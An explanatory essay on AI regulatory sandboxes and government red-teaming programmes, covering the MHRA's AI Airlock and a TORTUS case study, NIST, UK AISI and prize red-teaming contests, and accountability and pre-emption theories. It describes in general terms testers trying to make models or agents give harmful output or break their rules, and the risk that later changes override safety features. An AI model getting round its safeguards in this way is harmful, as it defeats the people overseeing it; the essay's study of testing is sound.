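# Regulatory sandboxes and voluntary red-teaming programmes for AI: what they test, who runs them and whether they produce public accountability

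## What AI sandboxes and government red-teaming programmes are

Regulatory sandboxes and red-teaming programmes are the two main ways governments test artificial intelligence (AI) systems where no general licensing law exists. In a regulatory sandbox, a firm develops or tries out a product for a limited time under a regulator's supervision, sometimes with relief from certain rules. In a red-teaming programme, officials or invited testers try to make an AI system produce harmful, false or forbidden output or actions to find its weaknesses. Sandboxes came to AI from financial regulation, and red teaming came from computer security.

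Firms join nearly all of these programmes by choice. Governments get an early look at the technology, and firms get advice or expert testing. The benefit to the public is harder to establish. A firm can learn a great deal from a trial while the patients, borrowers or tenants affected by its product never hear that it took place. This leads to two disputes. One is whether the programmes make anyone answerable to the public. The other is whether they replace binding rules (legal duties backed by a penalty or a power to stop the activity) or help governments write and enforce them.

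### The regulatory sandbox

The basic design comes from Britain's Financial Conduct Authority (FCA), which supervises financial firms. In *Regulatory sandbox*, a November 2015 report to the Treasury, the FCA proposed a "safe space" where businesses could try new products "without immediately incurring all the normal regulatory consequences". Applications opened in June 2016. According to the FCA's *Regulatory sandbox lessons learned report* (2017), an applicant had to be in or supporting UK financial services, offer something genuinely new, show a benefit to consumers, need the sandbox, and be ready to test. Each accepted firm got a case officer. The FCA could also grant a restricted authorisation (a licence limited to the scale of the test), waive particular rules, give individual guidance, or promise in a letter not to take enforcement action. In return, the firm had to plan how to end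 the test without harming customers and send the FCA a final report. The FCA accepted 50 of the 146 applicants in the first two rounds, and 41 had started testing by October 2017. The stated aim was to promote competition in the interests of consumers, with new products reaching the market sooner and at lower cost. By the early 2020s more than 70 jurisdictions had a sandbox, according to *Operationalising AI Regulatory Sandboxes* by Buscemi, Simonetto and colleagues (2025).

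AI sandboxes follow this outline and differ mainly in how much legal relief they give firms. Under the European Union's AI Act, the national body that supervises AI systems, known as the competent authority, runs the sandbox. A firm that follows the authority's guidance in good faith is exempt from administrative fines during the trial but must still compensate anyone it harms, according to The Regulatory Review's *Will AI Regulatory Sandboxes Work?*. Other schemes offer little beyond advice and a structured trial.

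Engineers also use the word "sandbox" for a test environment, an isolated computer set-up in which they run a model. This environment may be part of a regulatory sandbox or operate without a regulator's involvement. A growing number of European initiatives carry the label "AI sandbox", and Buscemi and colleagues consider it essential to distinguish the technical kind from the regulatory kind.

### One firm's path through a sandbox

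TORTUS AI, a British company, makes software that transcribes consultations between clinicians and patients, then uses a large language model to draft clinical notes and referral letters. Clinicians were already using it as a Class I medical device, the lowest-risk class in British law, which manufacturers may self-certify. But language models sometimes invent things, and if the software writes an unsupported diagnosis into a note, it has begun to influence treatment. Existing guidance does not make clear when a note-taking tool becomes a decision aid that belongs in a higher class. TORTUS took this question to the AI Airlock, the sandbox run by the Medicines and Healthcare products Regulatory Agency (MHRA).

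Applications for the Airlock's second phase opened on 23 June 2025 and closed three weeks later. The MHRA's *AI Airlock Sandbox Phase 2 Programme Report* (2026) records 51 applications, about three quarters of them from micro and small enterprises. Entry was free, but the MHRA's *AI Airlock Phase 2 application* required candidates to fund their own studies and find their own data.

Staff screened applications against published criteria, interviewed a shortlist and assembled a portfolio in which several products related to the same regulatory problem. A governance board of clinicians, officials, academics and industry representatives approved the selection of seven candidates in September. An applicant's chances therefore depended a good deal on how much the regulator could learn from its problem. The procedure was not designed to find the riskiest products on the market, and firms that wanted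 to avoid scrutiny could choose not to apply.

From November, TORTUS and the regulator's technical staff wrote a testing plan together, while the Airlock team mapped where the law was ambiguous or out of date. TORTUS had meant to vary many factors, including the type of clinic, the length of the consultation and the note template, but its users have hundreds of templates and the sample would have had to be enormous. They narrowed the plan to two safety mechanisms. The Shell, as the company calls it, compares a draft note with the transcript and removes or rewrites unsupported statements. The Context Guardrail screens what a clinician types into a free-text box and blocks instructions outside the product's purpose, such as a request for a treatment plan. Switching each mechanism on and off, across three kinds of typed text, gave 12 test conditions (2 × 2 × 3) for simulated consultations. Real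 consultations had eight conditions, because the typed text was either present or absent.

The plan also specified two measures. Precision is the share of passages in a note that the transcript or typed text supports. Drift is the share of passages with unsupported content that could plausibly affect a diagnosis, prescription or other clinical decision.

Testing began between December 2025 and January 2026 and took about five months, with another month for analysis. TORTUS ran its software on about 490 simulated consultations and on real consultations held by its users. In February, regulators, clinicians, patient representatives and the companies discussed hypothetical scenarios in workshops. According to a notice at the front of the MHRA's *AI Airlock Sandbox Phase 2 Case Study Report* (2026), the agency helped to shape the hypotheses and advised on methods, but the companies carried out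 all the virtual and real-world tests and the analysis themselves. TORTUS does not routinely keep recordings, transcripts or notes, so an outsider would struggle to repeat the real-world tests.

A sandbox project normally ends with an exit report, in which the authority records what was done and learned. In the Airlock, each candidate wrote its own case report, which the MHRA published in July 2026 with a warning that it was not a statement of agency policy, and the agency drew its own conclusions in the programme report. TORTUS disclosed that the Shell had cut drift in real notes from 2.9% of passages to 1.3%, and that the guardrail had made little difference in those notes. This is more disclosure than is usual in the FCA's older financial sandbox. The FCA promises to keep a firm's proposal confidential and to share nothing externally without consent unless the law compels it. It lists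 accepted firms on its website and states in its *Regulatory Sandbox* pages that acceptance is not an endorsement.

When the MHRA announced the Airlock pilot, it said that a place in it does not give a company permission to sell anything. TORTUS moved up to Class IIa through a separate, binding check by a different examiner. According to the company's press release, it received its certificate on 24 June 2026 from Scarlet NB UK, one of the approved bodies that audit manufacturers under medical device law. The case report published the following month still describes the product as a self-certified Class I device.

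### Red teaming and its three official forms

Most American discussions of red teaming start from the definition in President Biden's October 2023 executive order on AI, which President Trump revoked in January 2025. Carnegie Mellon University's *Supporting NIST’s Development of Guidelines on Red-teaming for Generative AI* (2024) paraphrases that definition as a structured testing effort that uses adversarial methods, often in a controlled environment and together with the developer, to find flaws such as harmful or discriminatory output, unforeseen behaviour or openings for misuse. The definition does not specify who attacks, how long they get or who reads the results, and government programmes have settled these points in three different ways.

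In a public exercise, an organiser invites people from outside the developer to attack AI systems under set rules and counts the successful attacks. The US National Institute of Standards and Technology (NIST) held one in autumn 2024 with Humane Intelligence, a non-profit. Any US resident aged 18 or over could enrol, and 457 people did, according to *Ask What Your Country Can Do For You* (Kennedy, Patlak and colleagues, 2025). They attacked three language models in three settings, trying to get harmful advice from a meal planner, factual errors from a travel adviser and plot spoilers from a film guide.

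A smaller event followed that October at a computer security conference, where testers drawn from the 30 highest scorers tested office software that four companies had submitted. Its government partner has not been named. Late in 2024, Singapore's Infocomm Media Development Authority (IMDA) ran a third exercise, on cultural and linguistic bias, with testers from nine countries.

In pre-deployment evaluation, an outside body tests a model before the developer releases it. The testers are specialists, often government employees, and the developer decides what access they get. Evaluators red-team the model and also measure what it can do when it cooperates fully, such as how much it helps with a cyberattack.

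In 2023 Britain set up the first state body for the purpose, now called the AI Security Institute (UK AISI). Its founding paper, *Introducing the AI Safety Institute* (2023), by the Department for Science, Innovation and Technology (DSIT), listed four subjects for early tests: capabilities that criminals or weapons-makers could use, effects on society, the strength of safeguards, and behaviour that might lead to loss of human control. According to the paper, the institute is not a regulator, will not declare any system "safe", and is not responsible for decisions to release systems.

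Prize contests are open to outsiders, as public exercises are, but they pay entrants who succeed. In spring 2025 Gray Swan, an American security company, ran one with backing from the UK AISI. Entrants tried to make AI agents (systems that act on a user's behalf, for instance by sending email) break their own rules. Prize money attracts skilled attackers, but it probably also draws them towards faults that a judge can score quickly. Hoda Heidari, a computer scientist at Carnegie Mellon, saw a related danger in vaguely defined exercises, where testers drift towards the risks that are easiest to explore.

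Heidari's group examined public accounts of six red-teaming exercises in the technology industry. Some organisers published examples of what went wrong, while others judged their findings too sensitive to publish. Few gave details of any fixes. According to Carnegie Mellon University, Heidari wanted every organiser to settle questions such as who would have access to the report and who could verify it.

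### Who runs the programmes

The operators range from medical and financial regulators to laboratories inside government ministries. The main federal tester in the United States is in the Commerce Department. It began as the US AI Safety Institute, became the Center for AI Standards and Innovation (CAISI) in 2025, and by October 2026 was called the Center for Advancing Innovation and Standards for Super Intelligence (CAISSI). Utah and Texas have their own sandbox laws, which let a state office agree to relax or suspend state rules for a firm during a trial.

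Only one of the 27 EU member states had a national sandbox in operation in May 2026, when EU legislators agreed to move the deadline for these sandboxes from August 2026 to August 2027. The British medical scheme is further along. It took 11 innovators through its first two phases, according to the MHRA's *AI Airlock* pages. A third phase opened in October 2026, and in November the MHRA added a separate strand for AI in mental health.

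| Who runs it | What it tests | Who may enter | Is entry voluntary? | What it publishes |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| EU competent authorities | AI systems not yet on the market, against the AI Act | Prospective providers; free for small firms and start-ups | Yes for firms; member states must offer a sandbox | Annual reports; individual exit reports only if firm and authority agree |
| UK medical regulator (MHRA) | AI medical devices, and how well current rules fit them | Device makers; since phase 3 also academics and other developers | Yes | Candidates' case reports and a programme report |
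| UK financial regulator (FCA) | Financial products, with or without AI | Firms that carry out or support regulated financial business | Yes | Names of accepted firms; proposals stay confidential |
| UK AISI | Capabilities and safeguards of the most advanced models | Developers that grant access | Yes | Selected findings |
| CAISI (now CAISSI) | Security-related capabilities and weaknesses of advanced models | Developers that sign an agreement | Yes | Selected evaluations |
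| Singapore's IMDA | Language models, for bias across languages and cultures | Developers that offer a model; testers from partner countries | Yes | A report on the exercise |
| US states (Utah, Texas) | AI products that state rules might hold back | Firms that apply to the state office | Yes | Yearly reports to the legislature |

A state institute can test a model without the developer's consent if the developer has published the model's weights (the numbers that make up the trained model) online, and the British institute's founding paper includes such models in its remit. The institute needs the developer's consent to test closed models, which include most of the strongest ones.

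### Accountability as three questions

In *Analysing and Assessing Accountability* (2007), Mark Bovens, a Dutch professor of public administration, defined accountability as a relationship between an actor and a forum. The actor has an obligation to explain and justify its conduct, the forum can question it and pass judgement, and the actor may face consequences. This is stricter than the way officials and companies use the word, which is loose enough to cover almost any test. Bovens divides accountability into three stages, and each suggests a question to ask about a sandbox or a red-teaming programme.

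1. What information reaches the forum? The actor has to report on what it did and how that turned out and, after a failure, justify itself. Publicity material does not count.
2. Who can ask questions? The forum may be a parliament, a court, an audit office or a journalist, but it has to be somebody in particular who can challenge the account. For this reason Bovens regards transparency as a precondition of accountability and no substitute for it.
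3. What consequences can follow? They may be formal, such as a fine or a veto, or informal, such as a ruined reputation. The possibility is enough, and the forum need not impose the penalty itself: an auditor may expose waste and leave the rest to parliament.

A scheme that firms enter voluntarily can still pass this test. Bovens accepts informal and even self-imposed obligations, such as voluntary audits, but he excludes cases where the actor is free to give whatever account it likes. It therefore matters whether a firm that has joined a voluntary scheme can still choose what to disclose and what to explain.

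The third question is the most open to argument. Some scholars hold that reporting, justifying and debating are enough. By their standard, a scheme with good reports and lively hearings would pass even if nobody could impose a sanction. Bovens disagrees because he considers an account without possible consequences to be only a non-committal provision of information. American writers often use "accountable" much more broadly, to mean roughly "well run", and a sandbox that makes products safer would then be accountable by definition. Bovens objects on practical grounds that so broad a term combines qualities that nobody can measure on a single scale.

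The narrow definition also separates accountability from participation. In Bovens's scheme, public input through open red teaming is participation, because the developer does not have to justify anything to the people who attacked its model. Kennedy and colleagues, several of whom helped to organise the exercises they describe, argue that open red teaming brings the public into the governance of AI and serves the public interest, which may well be right.

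Holding a government testing body accountable is different from holding a developer accountable. DSIT's founding paper for the UK AISI refers to "publicly accountable evaluations". A minister presented that paper to Parliament, and Parliament can ask ministers how the institute spends its money, but none of this obliges a developer to explain why it released a model.

A programme can do good and still fail on all three counts. Suppose a firm sells housing associations an AI system that sorts tenants' repair requests by urgency. The firm joins a sandbox run by the housing regulator, and in the second month the testers notice that the system puts reports of damp near the bottom of the queue when the tenant writes in poor English. The firm retrains the model. The system misplaced one in five of these reports before the trial and one in fifty afterwards. The affected tenants now get repairs sooner,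 and nobody involved has acted in bad faith.

The regulator then publishes a two-page summary stating that "a participant improved the fairness of a triage tool". Tenants do not learn the product's name, the size of the fault, or that three landlords had used the faulty version for a year. When a tenants' association asks for the test results, the regulator cites its confidentiality agreement with the firm, and no committee or court has a right to see them. The regulator promised at the outset to take no action over faults found in the trial, and it has no power to make the landlords reopen old requests. The firm's reputation is also safe, because nobody outside the scheme can connect it to the fault. Three measures would each have supplied a missing part of accountability without any change to the repaired software: a named report with the error rates, a hearing at which the association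 could question the firm, and a power to order a review of the old requests.

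## The arguments over whether voluntary testing replaces or supports binding rules

In the repair-queue example, the housing regulator learned from its sandbox that software can push a report of damp down the list because of the tenant's English. Its officials could use that finding to draft a rule requiring every landlord to test for the fault. Alternatively, a minister facing demands for such a rule could reply that the sandbox already deals with the problem. Defenders of voluntary testing expect the first outcome and critics expect the second. They disagree mostly about how firms, officials and campaigners behave, so an observer could check each side's arguments against what those groups do.

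### Learning before legislating

Defenders of voluntary testing usually start by arguing that firms know how their products fail, while the officials who write the rules often don't. Without that knowledge, officials can write a rule that bans something harmless and misses the fault that hurts people. A supervised trial lets them see the product in use before they settle the wording. This leads to better law only if the trial reveals what officials didn't know, the volunteers resemble the firms the rule will cover, and officials apply what they learn to the legislation.

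The TORTUS trial supplied missing figures on how often unsupported statements could affect a clinical decision. EU legislators have tried to get such lessons into law. As the EU Internet Law & Policy Blog's *Testbed Europe* (2026) points out, Article 57 of the AI Act makes "evidence-based regulatory learning" an objective of the sandboxes. It also requires reports with lessons and, where relevant, recommendations for revising the Act. An EU sandbox is therefore part of a binding law and can hardly replace it. No such law governs British testing of frontier models (the most capable general-purpose models at a given time), and nobody has to turn the results into rules.

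The best reply is that regulators may learn the wrong lessons from volunteers in a controlled trial. The legal scholar Saule Omarova, quoted in Brown and Piroska's *Governing Fintech and Fintech as Governance* (2021), warned that if a sandbox's criteria miss a product's harmful effects, the sandbox's data will be a poor guide to how the product performs outside it. Some market-wide effects may be impossible to test in a sandbox. The Ada Lovelace Institute's *Safety first?* (2024), which drew on conversations with dozens of people in the field, raised a similar problem with model testing, noting that an evaluation of GPT-4 reveals very little about the safety of an app built on it.

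These objections weaken the claim that trials lead to the right rules, but they do not show that officials would write better rules without trials. Delay is a more serious worry, because there is always another product to learn from, and *Testbed Europe* describes the AI Act itself as a space for perpetual experimentation. If the learning argument is right, new guidance or amendments should follow within a few years of the trials and cite their findings. It would count against the argument if regulators kept publishing "lessons learned" reports without changing the rules.

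### Cooperation and the threat behind it

Testers of frontier models need access that only the developer can easily give them. In July 2026 the UK AISI ran models with the developers' cyber classifiers (filters for hacking requests) switched off, to measure the most the models could do, according to eWeek's *UK Weighs Statutory AI Pre-Deployment Testing Amid Agent Security Incidents* (2026). Such a test is hard to run against a developer's wishes. Defenders of the voluntary system fear that a developer forced to cooperate would hand over only the minimum and have its lawyers contest the rest.

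The British record gives them some support. In May 2024 the Ada Lovelace Institute wrote that three of the four major developers had not given the UK AISI the pre-release access it had requested to their latest models. In July 2026 the AI minister, Kanishka Narayan, told Parliament that AISI was getting early access to recent core models from Google DeepMind, Anthropic and OpenAI. No new law had required the companies to provide it. CEPA's *Britain Sets AI Safety Standards* gives part of the credit to AISI's hiring from DeepMind and other leading laboratories, which it says helped the companies trust AISI.

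Ministers also argue that unilateral British rules could restrict access to models developed overseas. The business secretary, Jonathan Reynolds, gave this reason for rejecting mandatory independent testing in December 2026, according to Business Quarter's *Government resists mandatory frontier AI testing* (2026). The Ada Lovelace Institute had taken the opposite view in 2024, arguing that Britain could make access for testers a condition of doing business in a market of nearly 70 million people, preferably in step with the United States and the EU. Britain has never imposed this condition, so neither prediction has been tested.

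Critics also object that under voluntary testing, the developer decides how much access to give and for how long. In 2024, access usually meant sending prompts to a model, with no view of the training data. In *Britain’s AI Assurance Approach Needs a Second Act*, Cavanaugh and Camilleri (2026) call the UK AISI highly effective and credit it with finding dozens of vulnerabilities, but they think its way of working is under threat because it has no legal power to make companies share models. In July 2026, the Ada Lovelace Institute called for a regulator that could compel access and set conditions for release, according to MLex's *UK AI model testing leaves regulatory enforcement gap, says top research group* (2026). In November, a House of Commons committee's report, *Guardrails for growth* (2026), also listed the lack of statutory access powers as a gap.

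In 1992, Ian Ayres and John Braithwaite proposed responsive regulation, which combines persuasion with compulsion. In their theory, a regulator should begin by cooperating, punish a firm that cheats, and cooperate again once the firm complies. Game theorists call this strategy tit-for-tat. The regulator's tools form a pyramid, with persuasion at the broad base because most cases end there. In one version, the levels above it are a warning letter, a fine, criminal prosecution, suspension of the firm's licence and permanent loss of the licence. Braithwaite explains in *Responsive regulation* that showing firms the regulator can escalate gives them a reason to solve problems cooperatively at the base.

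On this account, voluntary testing works well when backed by binding rules and poorly without them. The theory also complicates the fear that compulsion makes firms less cooperative. A firm's staff do tell more to inspectors who try friendly persuasion than to those who act as enforcers, but partly because they fear a penalty and expect gentler treatment if they help. They lack this reason to cooperate if the agency never punishes anyone.

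The pyramid works only under certain conditions. The regulator and the firm must deal with each other repeatedly, since a firm that expects a single encounter gains by cheating. Frontier developers, who bring one model after another to the same institute, probably meet this condition more easily than a start-up that passes through a sandbox once. The regulator also needs steps between a polite letter and a total ban, because firms know it will rarely be willing to impose a ban. Finally, it needs enough money. Braithwaite (2005), in *Responsive Regulation and Developing Economies*, accepts that the approach needs a "big stick" at the peak and that big sticks are expensive. The Ada Lovelace Institute put the usual cost of an effective safety regulator at more than £100 million a year.

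The UK AISI can use only voluntary cooperation, the base of Ayres and Braithwaite's pyramid. Any escalation would have to come from Parliament, so the credibility of that threat depends on what ministers say. In August 2026 Narayan told Reuters that the government would consider regulation if voluntary safeguards no longer protected the public, according to the law firm TLT (2026). Four months later Reynolds spoke against a testing law. A developer deciding how much of its next model to share has to guess which statement describes the government's intentions. If Ayres and Braithwaite are right, developers should give AISI more access when a law looks likely and less when ministers rule one out. Access should stay the same in both cases if cooperation works by trust alone.

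### Voluntary effort as a way to forestall law

Critics suspect that a firm facing a costly rule will volunteer just enough to make the rule seem unnecessary. Maxwell, Lyon and Hackett (2000) modelled this suspicion in *Self-Regulation and Social Welfare*, comparing political campaigning to a new competitor's entry into a market. Campaigning takes consumers time and money, so firms can deter it by restraining themselves first. This makes the potential campaigners better off, whereas in the usual models of market entry an established firm deters a newcomer by worsening its prospects.

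A simplified version needs three quantities. A mandatory rule M is worth B(M) to the public, the firms' voluntary effort V is worth B(V), and a campaign for the rule costs c. The campaign is assumed to succeed if it takes place. The campaigners stay quiet when the extra benefit of the rule does not exceed the cost of winning it:

B(M) − B(V) ≤ c

Suppose that a law requiring independent tests of AI models would be worth 100 to the public and that a campaign for it would cost 30. If developers do nothing, campaigners get the law passed and the public gains 70 after the cost of the campaign. If developers volunteer testing worth 70, the law would add only 30, which is no more than the campaign would cost, so there is no campaign and no law passes. The public still gains 70, and developers gain if voluntary testing costs them less than the law would have. In this case, voluntary testing replaces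 a binding rule without harming anyone.

In the model, firms offer more testing when campaigners are stronger. If better organisation cuts the cost of a campaign to 10, developers have to offer testing worth 90 to prevent it. Maxwell and colleagues found a similar pattern in data on toxic chemicals. Using membership of conservation groups as a proxy for the threat of regulation, they found that firms reduced their releases in response to a greater threat.

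The comforting result assumes that campaigners know what the voluntary effort is worth. The following example, which extends Maxwell and colleagues' paper and does not appear in it, drops that assumption. Suppose the developers' testing is worth 40 but the public believes it is worth 70. The campaigners see a gap of 30 between the testing and the law, so they don't campaign. Had they known the true value, they would have seen a gap of 60, spent 30 on the campaign and won the law.

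| True worth of voluntary testing | What the public believes | Do campaigners act? | What the public ends up with |
|---|---|---|---|
| 70 | 70 | No | 70 |
| 40 | 40 | Yes | 100 − 30 = 70 |
| 40 | 70 | No | 40 |

The mistaken belief leaves the public 30 worse off, and the developers have avoided both the law and the more thorough testing they would have needed to prevent the law honestly. This can happen without anyone lying, because people may assume that a test with a government institute's name on it was thorough.

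In the extended model, disclosure makes the difference between the harmless case and the harmful one. Campaigners do not need an exact figure, because any evidence that brings their estimate below 70 makes a campaign worthwhile, and developers must then improve the testing or face the law. An announcement that a test took place cannot lower their estimate, and may have created the mistaken belief. Outsiders need to know what the testers tried, what they found and what the developer changed afterwards.

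The model also treats the proposed rule as fixed, although firms can lobby over its content. In a model by de Bettignies and Robinson, firms sometimes lobby for inefficient rules and then profit from acting as "good citizens" under them. Corporate responsibility can raise or lower social welfare in that model, depending on the cost of political capture.

Malhotra, Monin and Tomz (2018), in *Does Private Regulation Preempt Public Regulation?*, used experiments to test whether voluntary environmental programmes make voters, activists and government officials press less for regulation. Relatively modest programmes made all three groups less inclined to seek stricter government rules, especially when every company in the industry joined. In one example, companies promised containers with either 30% or 70% recycled content as an alternative to a ban on plastic food packaging. Malhotra (2019) reports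 simulations in which supporters of regulation prevailed in 68% of cases when companies did nothing, 16% when the whole industry made a shallow effort and 4% when it made a deep one. A shallow effort by the whole industry thus had most of the effect of a deep one, which is close to the mistaken belief in the extended model.

A later and larger study, Kim, Macey and Underhill's *Does ESG Crowd Out Support For Government Regulation?* (2023), found much less of an effect in two experiments with more than 2,800 Americans. Coca-Cola's pledges on plastic waste had no statistically significant effect on support for bottle-deposit laws. Walmart's efforts to protect bees raised support for regulating insecticides by about 3 points out of 100. Participants who read about Walmart were more inclined to believe that the problem was already being solved, but they also thought the company less likely to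 oppose a law, and these two beliefs had opposite effects on support. When Kim and colleagues repeated the earlier study's whole-industry test, they found no effect in the full sample and a drop of less than 2 points among participants who passed a check on their beliefs.

On this evidence, voluntary testing is unlikely to make the general public much more complacent. But Kim and colleagues did not examine the effect of firms lobbying regulators directly, and rules for testing AI models probably depend more on ministers than on public opinion. In *Burnham should regulate AI at the model level*, Ritchie replies to people who say that Britain needs no further protection because the UK AISI already provides it. He objects that the institute can advise a developer to reduce a risk but cannot force it to. The exchange shows that people use voluntary testing as an argument against legislation,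 but not that the argument changed the government's mind.

If the pre-emption account is right, firms are likely to announce voluntary schemes while a bill is advancing, put more work into recruiting the whole industry than into making the tests more thorough, and lose interest once the bill fails.

### Regulators who need their participants

An authority that runs a sandbox wants it to succeed, and the easiest success to show is satisfied participants with products on the market. In its 2015 proposal, the FCA wrote that it had to keep Britain "an attractive market" for financial technology. A regulator with that aim may hesitate to fail the firms it has invited in. Regulatory capture, in which a regulator comes to serve the industry it supervises, need not involve bribery or bad faith.

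Testers' reliance on developers for access, and often for staff and technical knowledge, adds to the risk. According to LawAI (2026), Meta reportedly offered one AI researcher a package worth €190 million, more than the annual budget of CAISI, the European AI Office or the UK AISI. CAISI had roughly $10 million, and a body that small cannot easily replace the help of the companies it examines.

The recruitment that CEPA praises for building trust looks more worrying from this side of the argument, but without it, testers may not understand what they are testing. A better safeguard is to have one body advise the company and another judge its product. TORTUS got advice from the MHRA in the sandbox and its certificate from a different body under binding law. Braithwaite argues that unless a third party also takes part, money will capture and corrupt regulation. Trade unions, patient groups or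 tenants' associations could play that role. Brown and Piroska found that consumer groups could comment on the FCA's sandbox only by invitation and after the fact.

A programme captured by the firms it oversees would probably seldom expel a participant or publish a finding that damages one, and its conditions would probably become easier over time. These signs are hard to interpret, because a sandbox that selects careful firms would also have few failures to report. Outsiders would need to see the test results to tell a captured programme from a selective one.

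### Participation as a seal of approval

Brown and Piroska make a narrower charge, for which they coined the term "riskwashing", by analogy with greenwashing. A regulator riskwashes when it makes a company's product seem less risky through a superficial or narrow imitation of risk assessment. They trace the effect to three features of the FCA's sandbox. Trials with a few well-chosen customers cannot reveal what a product does to the financial system as a whole. The firm and the regulator talk in private, which makes it easy to be selective about what outsiders hear. And the sandbox team helps to shape the product's risks during the trial, so it cannot judge them independently at the end.

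Brown and Piroska based their argument on documents because the FCA's sandbox team declined to answer their detailed questions. They did not count misleading advertisements or measure what customers believed. Their point about the financial system is also a weaker argument against voluntary schemes than it looks, because a compulsory test of one product would miss the same effects. Secrecy and lack of independence are stronger objections, though the MHRA's sandbox is much less secretive than the FCA's.

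Regulators reply that they disclaim any endorsement, as the FCA and the UK AISI both do, but investors may still read acceptance as a mark of quality. The Regulatory Review cites a study in which firms in the FCA's sandbox raised significantly more capital than comparable firms outside it. That finding is consistent with riskwashing, but equally consistent with the sandbox picking good firms or making them better.

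A similar problem arises in model testing. The Ada Lovelace Institute warned in 2024 of a "bait-and-switch", in which a government institute may test one version of a model while the public gets another. Small later changes can also override the model's safety features. A truthful statement that a government tested the model would then mislead people about the product they are using. If the riskwashing argument is right, companies will publicise their participation more prominently than their results, and customers will trust the product more even when the published findings are poor or missing.

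### Choosing the most lenient sandbox

Where several authorities offer a sandbox, a firm can apply to the one with the least demanding conditions. An authority that wants applicants may then relax its own conditions, and neighbouring authorities may do the same. This can happen only if firms are able to move and care more about leniency than good advice, and if a trial in one place is useful elsewhere.

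The EU's design creates the opportunity because each member state has to provide for a sandbox, and a firm may use its sandbox documents to help show that it complies with an Act that applies across the Union. The obvious remedy is central supervision. *Regulating Fintech in the EU* (2020) proposed that member states run financial sandboxes with endorsement, support and monitoring by EU institutions. For AI, the European Commission has drafted common rules that require an agreed plan for every participant, with objectives, methods and safeguards. EU legislators have also allowed for a sandbox at Union level.

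The danger of firms shopping for the most lenient authority will stay mostly theoretical until more member states open their sandboxes. Firms may also prefer a strict authority if its expertise saves them trouble later. If shopping does become common, applications will probably shift towards the authorities with the lightest conditions, and authorities that lose applicants will probably loosen theirs.

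### Observations that would separate the two views

Some evidence fits both views. Under either one, firms would volunteer more when a law may be coming, and a programme that makes products safer could still have helped to prevent a law. The following observations are more useful for deciding between them.

- **After a serious fault.** If voluntary testing supports binding rules, an authority orders a remedy or legislators tighten the law. If it replaces them, the developer makes another promise and the matter ends there.
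- **Use of the findings.** Supporters expect to find test results cited in new rules and enforcement decisions. Critics expect ministers and companies to cite the existence of testing as a reason to have no new rules.
- **Content of publications.** A programme that supports binding rules gives outsiders enough detail to judge a named product, including its failures. One that replaces them publishes the names of participants and little else.
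- **Access under compulsion.** If compulsion sours cooperation, testers with legal powers should get less from the same developers than testers without them. Equal or better access would remove a main reason for keeping testing voluntary.
- **Effort after the threat has passed.** When a bill fails, the pre-emption account predicts shallower tests and fewer participants. Developers who joined to improve their products should carry on as before.

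## What sandbox laws say about entry, testing and publication

Outsiders' access to the results of a sandbox trial depends first on the law that governs the sandbox. The EU has the most detailed rules, in Articles 57 to 61 of the AI Act and in an implementing regulation that the European Commission adopted in November 2026. Utah and Texas have much shorter statutes, and a US Senate bill introduced in 2025 proposed a federal scheme. These texts set out what a regulator must do, may do and may withhold. They are poor evidence of what regulators do in practice, since an authority may go years without using its power to stop a dangerous test.

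Article 58 of the Act left the practical details of sandboxes to the European Commission, which drafted them in December 2025 and took comments until 13 January 2026, according to its notice *Regulatory Sandboxes*. Legislators then amended the Act itself through the Digital Omnibus on AI, which appeared in the EU's Official Journal on 24 July and took effect three days later, as Cuatrecasas' *Digital Omnibus on AI has been published* (2026) records. The Commission's final rules became law on 10 November as Implementing Regulation 2026/2487. Europalov, a Norwegian website that tracks EU legislation, reproduces the regulation's recitals (the introductory paragraphs that explain its purpose) in *Kommisjonens gjennomføringsforordning (EU) 2026/2487* (2026).

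### Who gets in

Any company or public body that develops an AI system may apply to join an EU sandbox, alone or with an organisation that plans to use the system. The Commission's draft, *Commission Implementing Regulation* (2025), required the system to be new to the market or about to be substantially modified. The second option admitted products already in use. In the repair-queue example, three landlords had been using the faulty software for a year, so under the draft its maker could have entered a sandbox only by planning a substantial modification.

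The authority has three months to answer an application. The draft gave it five things to weigh:

- whether the project needs a sandbox because of a particular legal or practical difficulty
- how much the regulator and the wider sector could learn from it
- what it would contribute to the public interest and to EU policy
- how mature and economically viable it is
- how innovative the system is

This list does not include how much harm a product could do. A risky product that raises no new legal question would score badly on the first two points, much as it would have in the British medical sandbox. The European Data Protection Supervisor (EDPS, 2026) objected to the test of economic viability because the Act does not mention it and officials might find it impossible to apply. The recitals of the final regulation mention a proposal's maturity but not its viability. They also let an authority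 count a project's contribution to competitiveness when assessing the public interest, so a firm can score on that point by strengthening European industry.

Rejected applicants may appeal. According to the final recitals, the appeal procedure should let them present their case and see their file, and the authority has to give reasons. People who will be subject to a firm's tests have no equivalent right to contest the firm's admission. Their nearest remedy is Article 85 of the Act, which lets anyone who suspects a breach complain to the market surveillance authority, the body that polices AI products on sale.

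Small and medium-sized firms, including start-ups, and public bodies enter free unless the project causes exceptional costs. Small and medium-sized firms with an office or branch in the EU also get priority. Authorities may charge larger companies the actual cost of the service. Free entry may not be enough for a small firm, because it needs lawyers and compliance staff to apply and then deal with a supervisor for months. The Regulatory Review reports that critics worry this burden falls proportionally harder on small firms than on multinationals.

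### The plan, the data and the people in the test

Once an authority has chosen a project, it agrees a sandbox plan with the firm. The draft required the plan to set out the timetable, the aims and the legal duties that the trial would examine. The plan also had to state whether the system processed personal data and, where the risks called for it, how the firm would manage and report serious incidents. The two sides could later agree to change the plan. The draft gave outsiders no chance to comment on the plan, although the firm's protection from fines, described below, depends on following it.

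Training an AI system often requires personal data collected for another purpose, and European data protection law restricts such reuse. Article 59 loosens the restriction inside a sandbox for systems that serve a substantial public interest in certain fields, among them public health, transport safety and the quality of public services. For example, a firm building a tumour detector could train it in a sandbox on scans that a hospital took to treat patients, if anonymised or artificial data would not work. The Future of Life Institute's *AI Regulatory Sandbox Approaches* (2025) summarises the main conditions: the firm has to keep the data secure, share it with nobody outside and delete it after use. The processing must not lead to decisions about the patients.

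Article 59 also requires a short public summary of the project, its objectives and its expected results. A patient could learn from the summary that a firm hoped to detect tumours earlier, but the article does not require an update if the detector misses them.

A firm whose product falls outside the listed fields has no such permission and needs an ordinary legal basis for using the data. The EDPS asked the Commission to state this explicitly so that national authorities would not take different approaches. The final recitals do not include that statement, but under them data protection authorities should join any project that processes personal data and supervise the processing.

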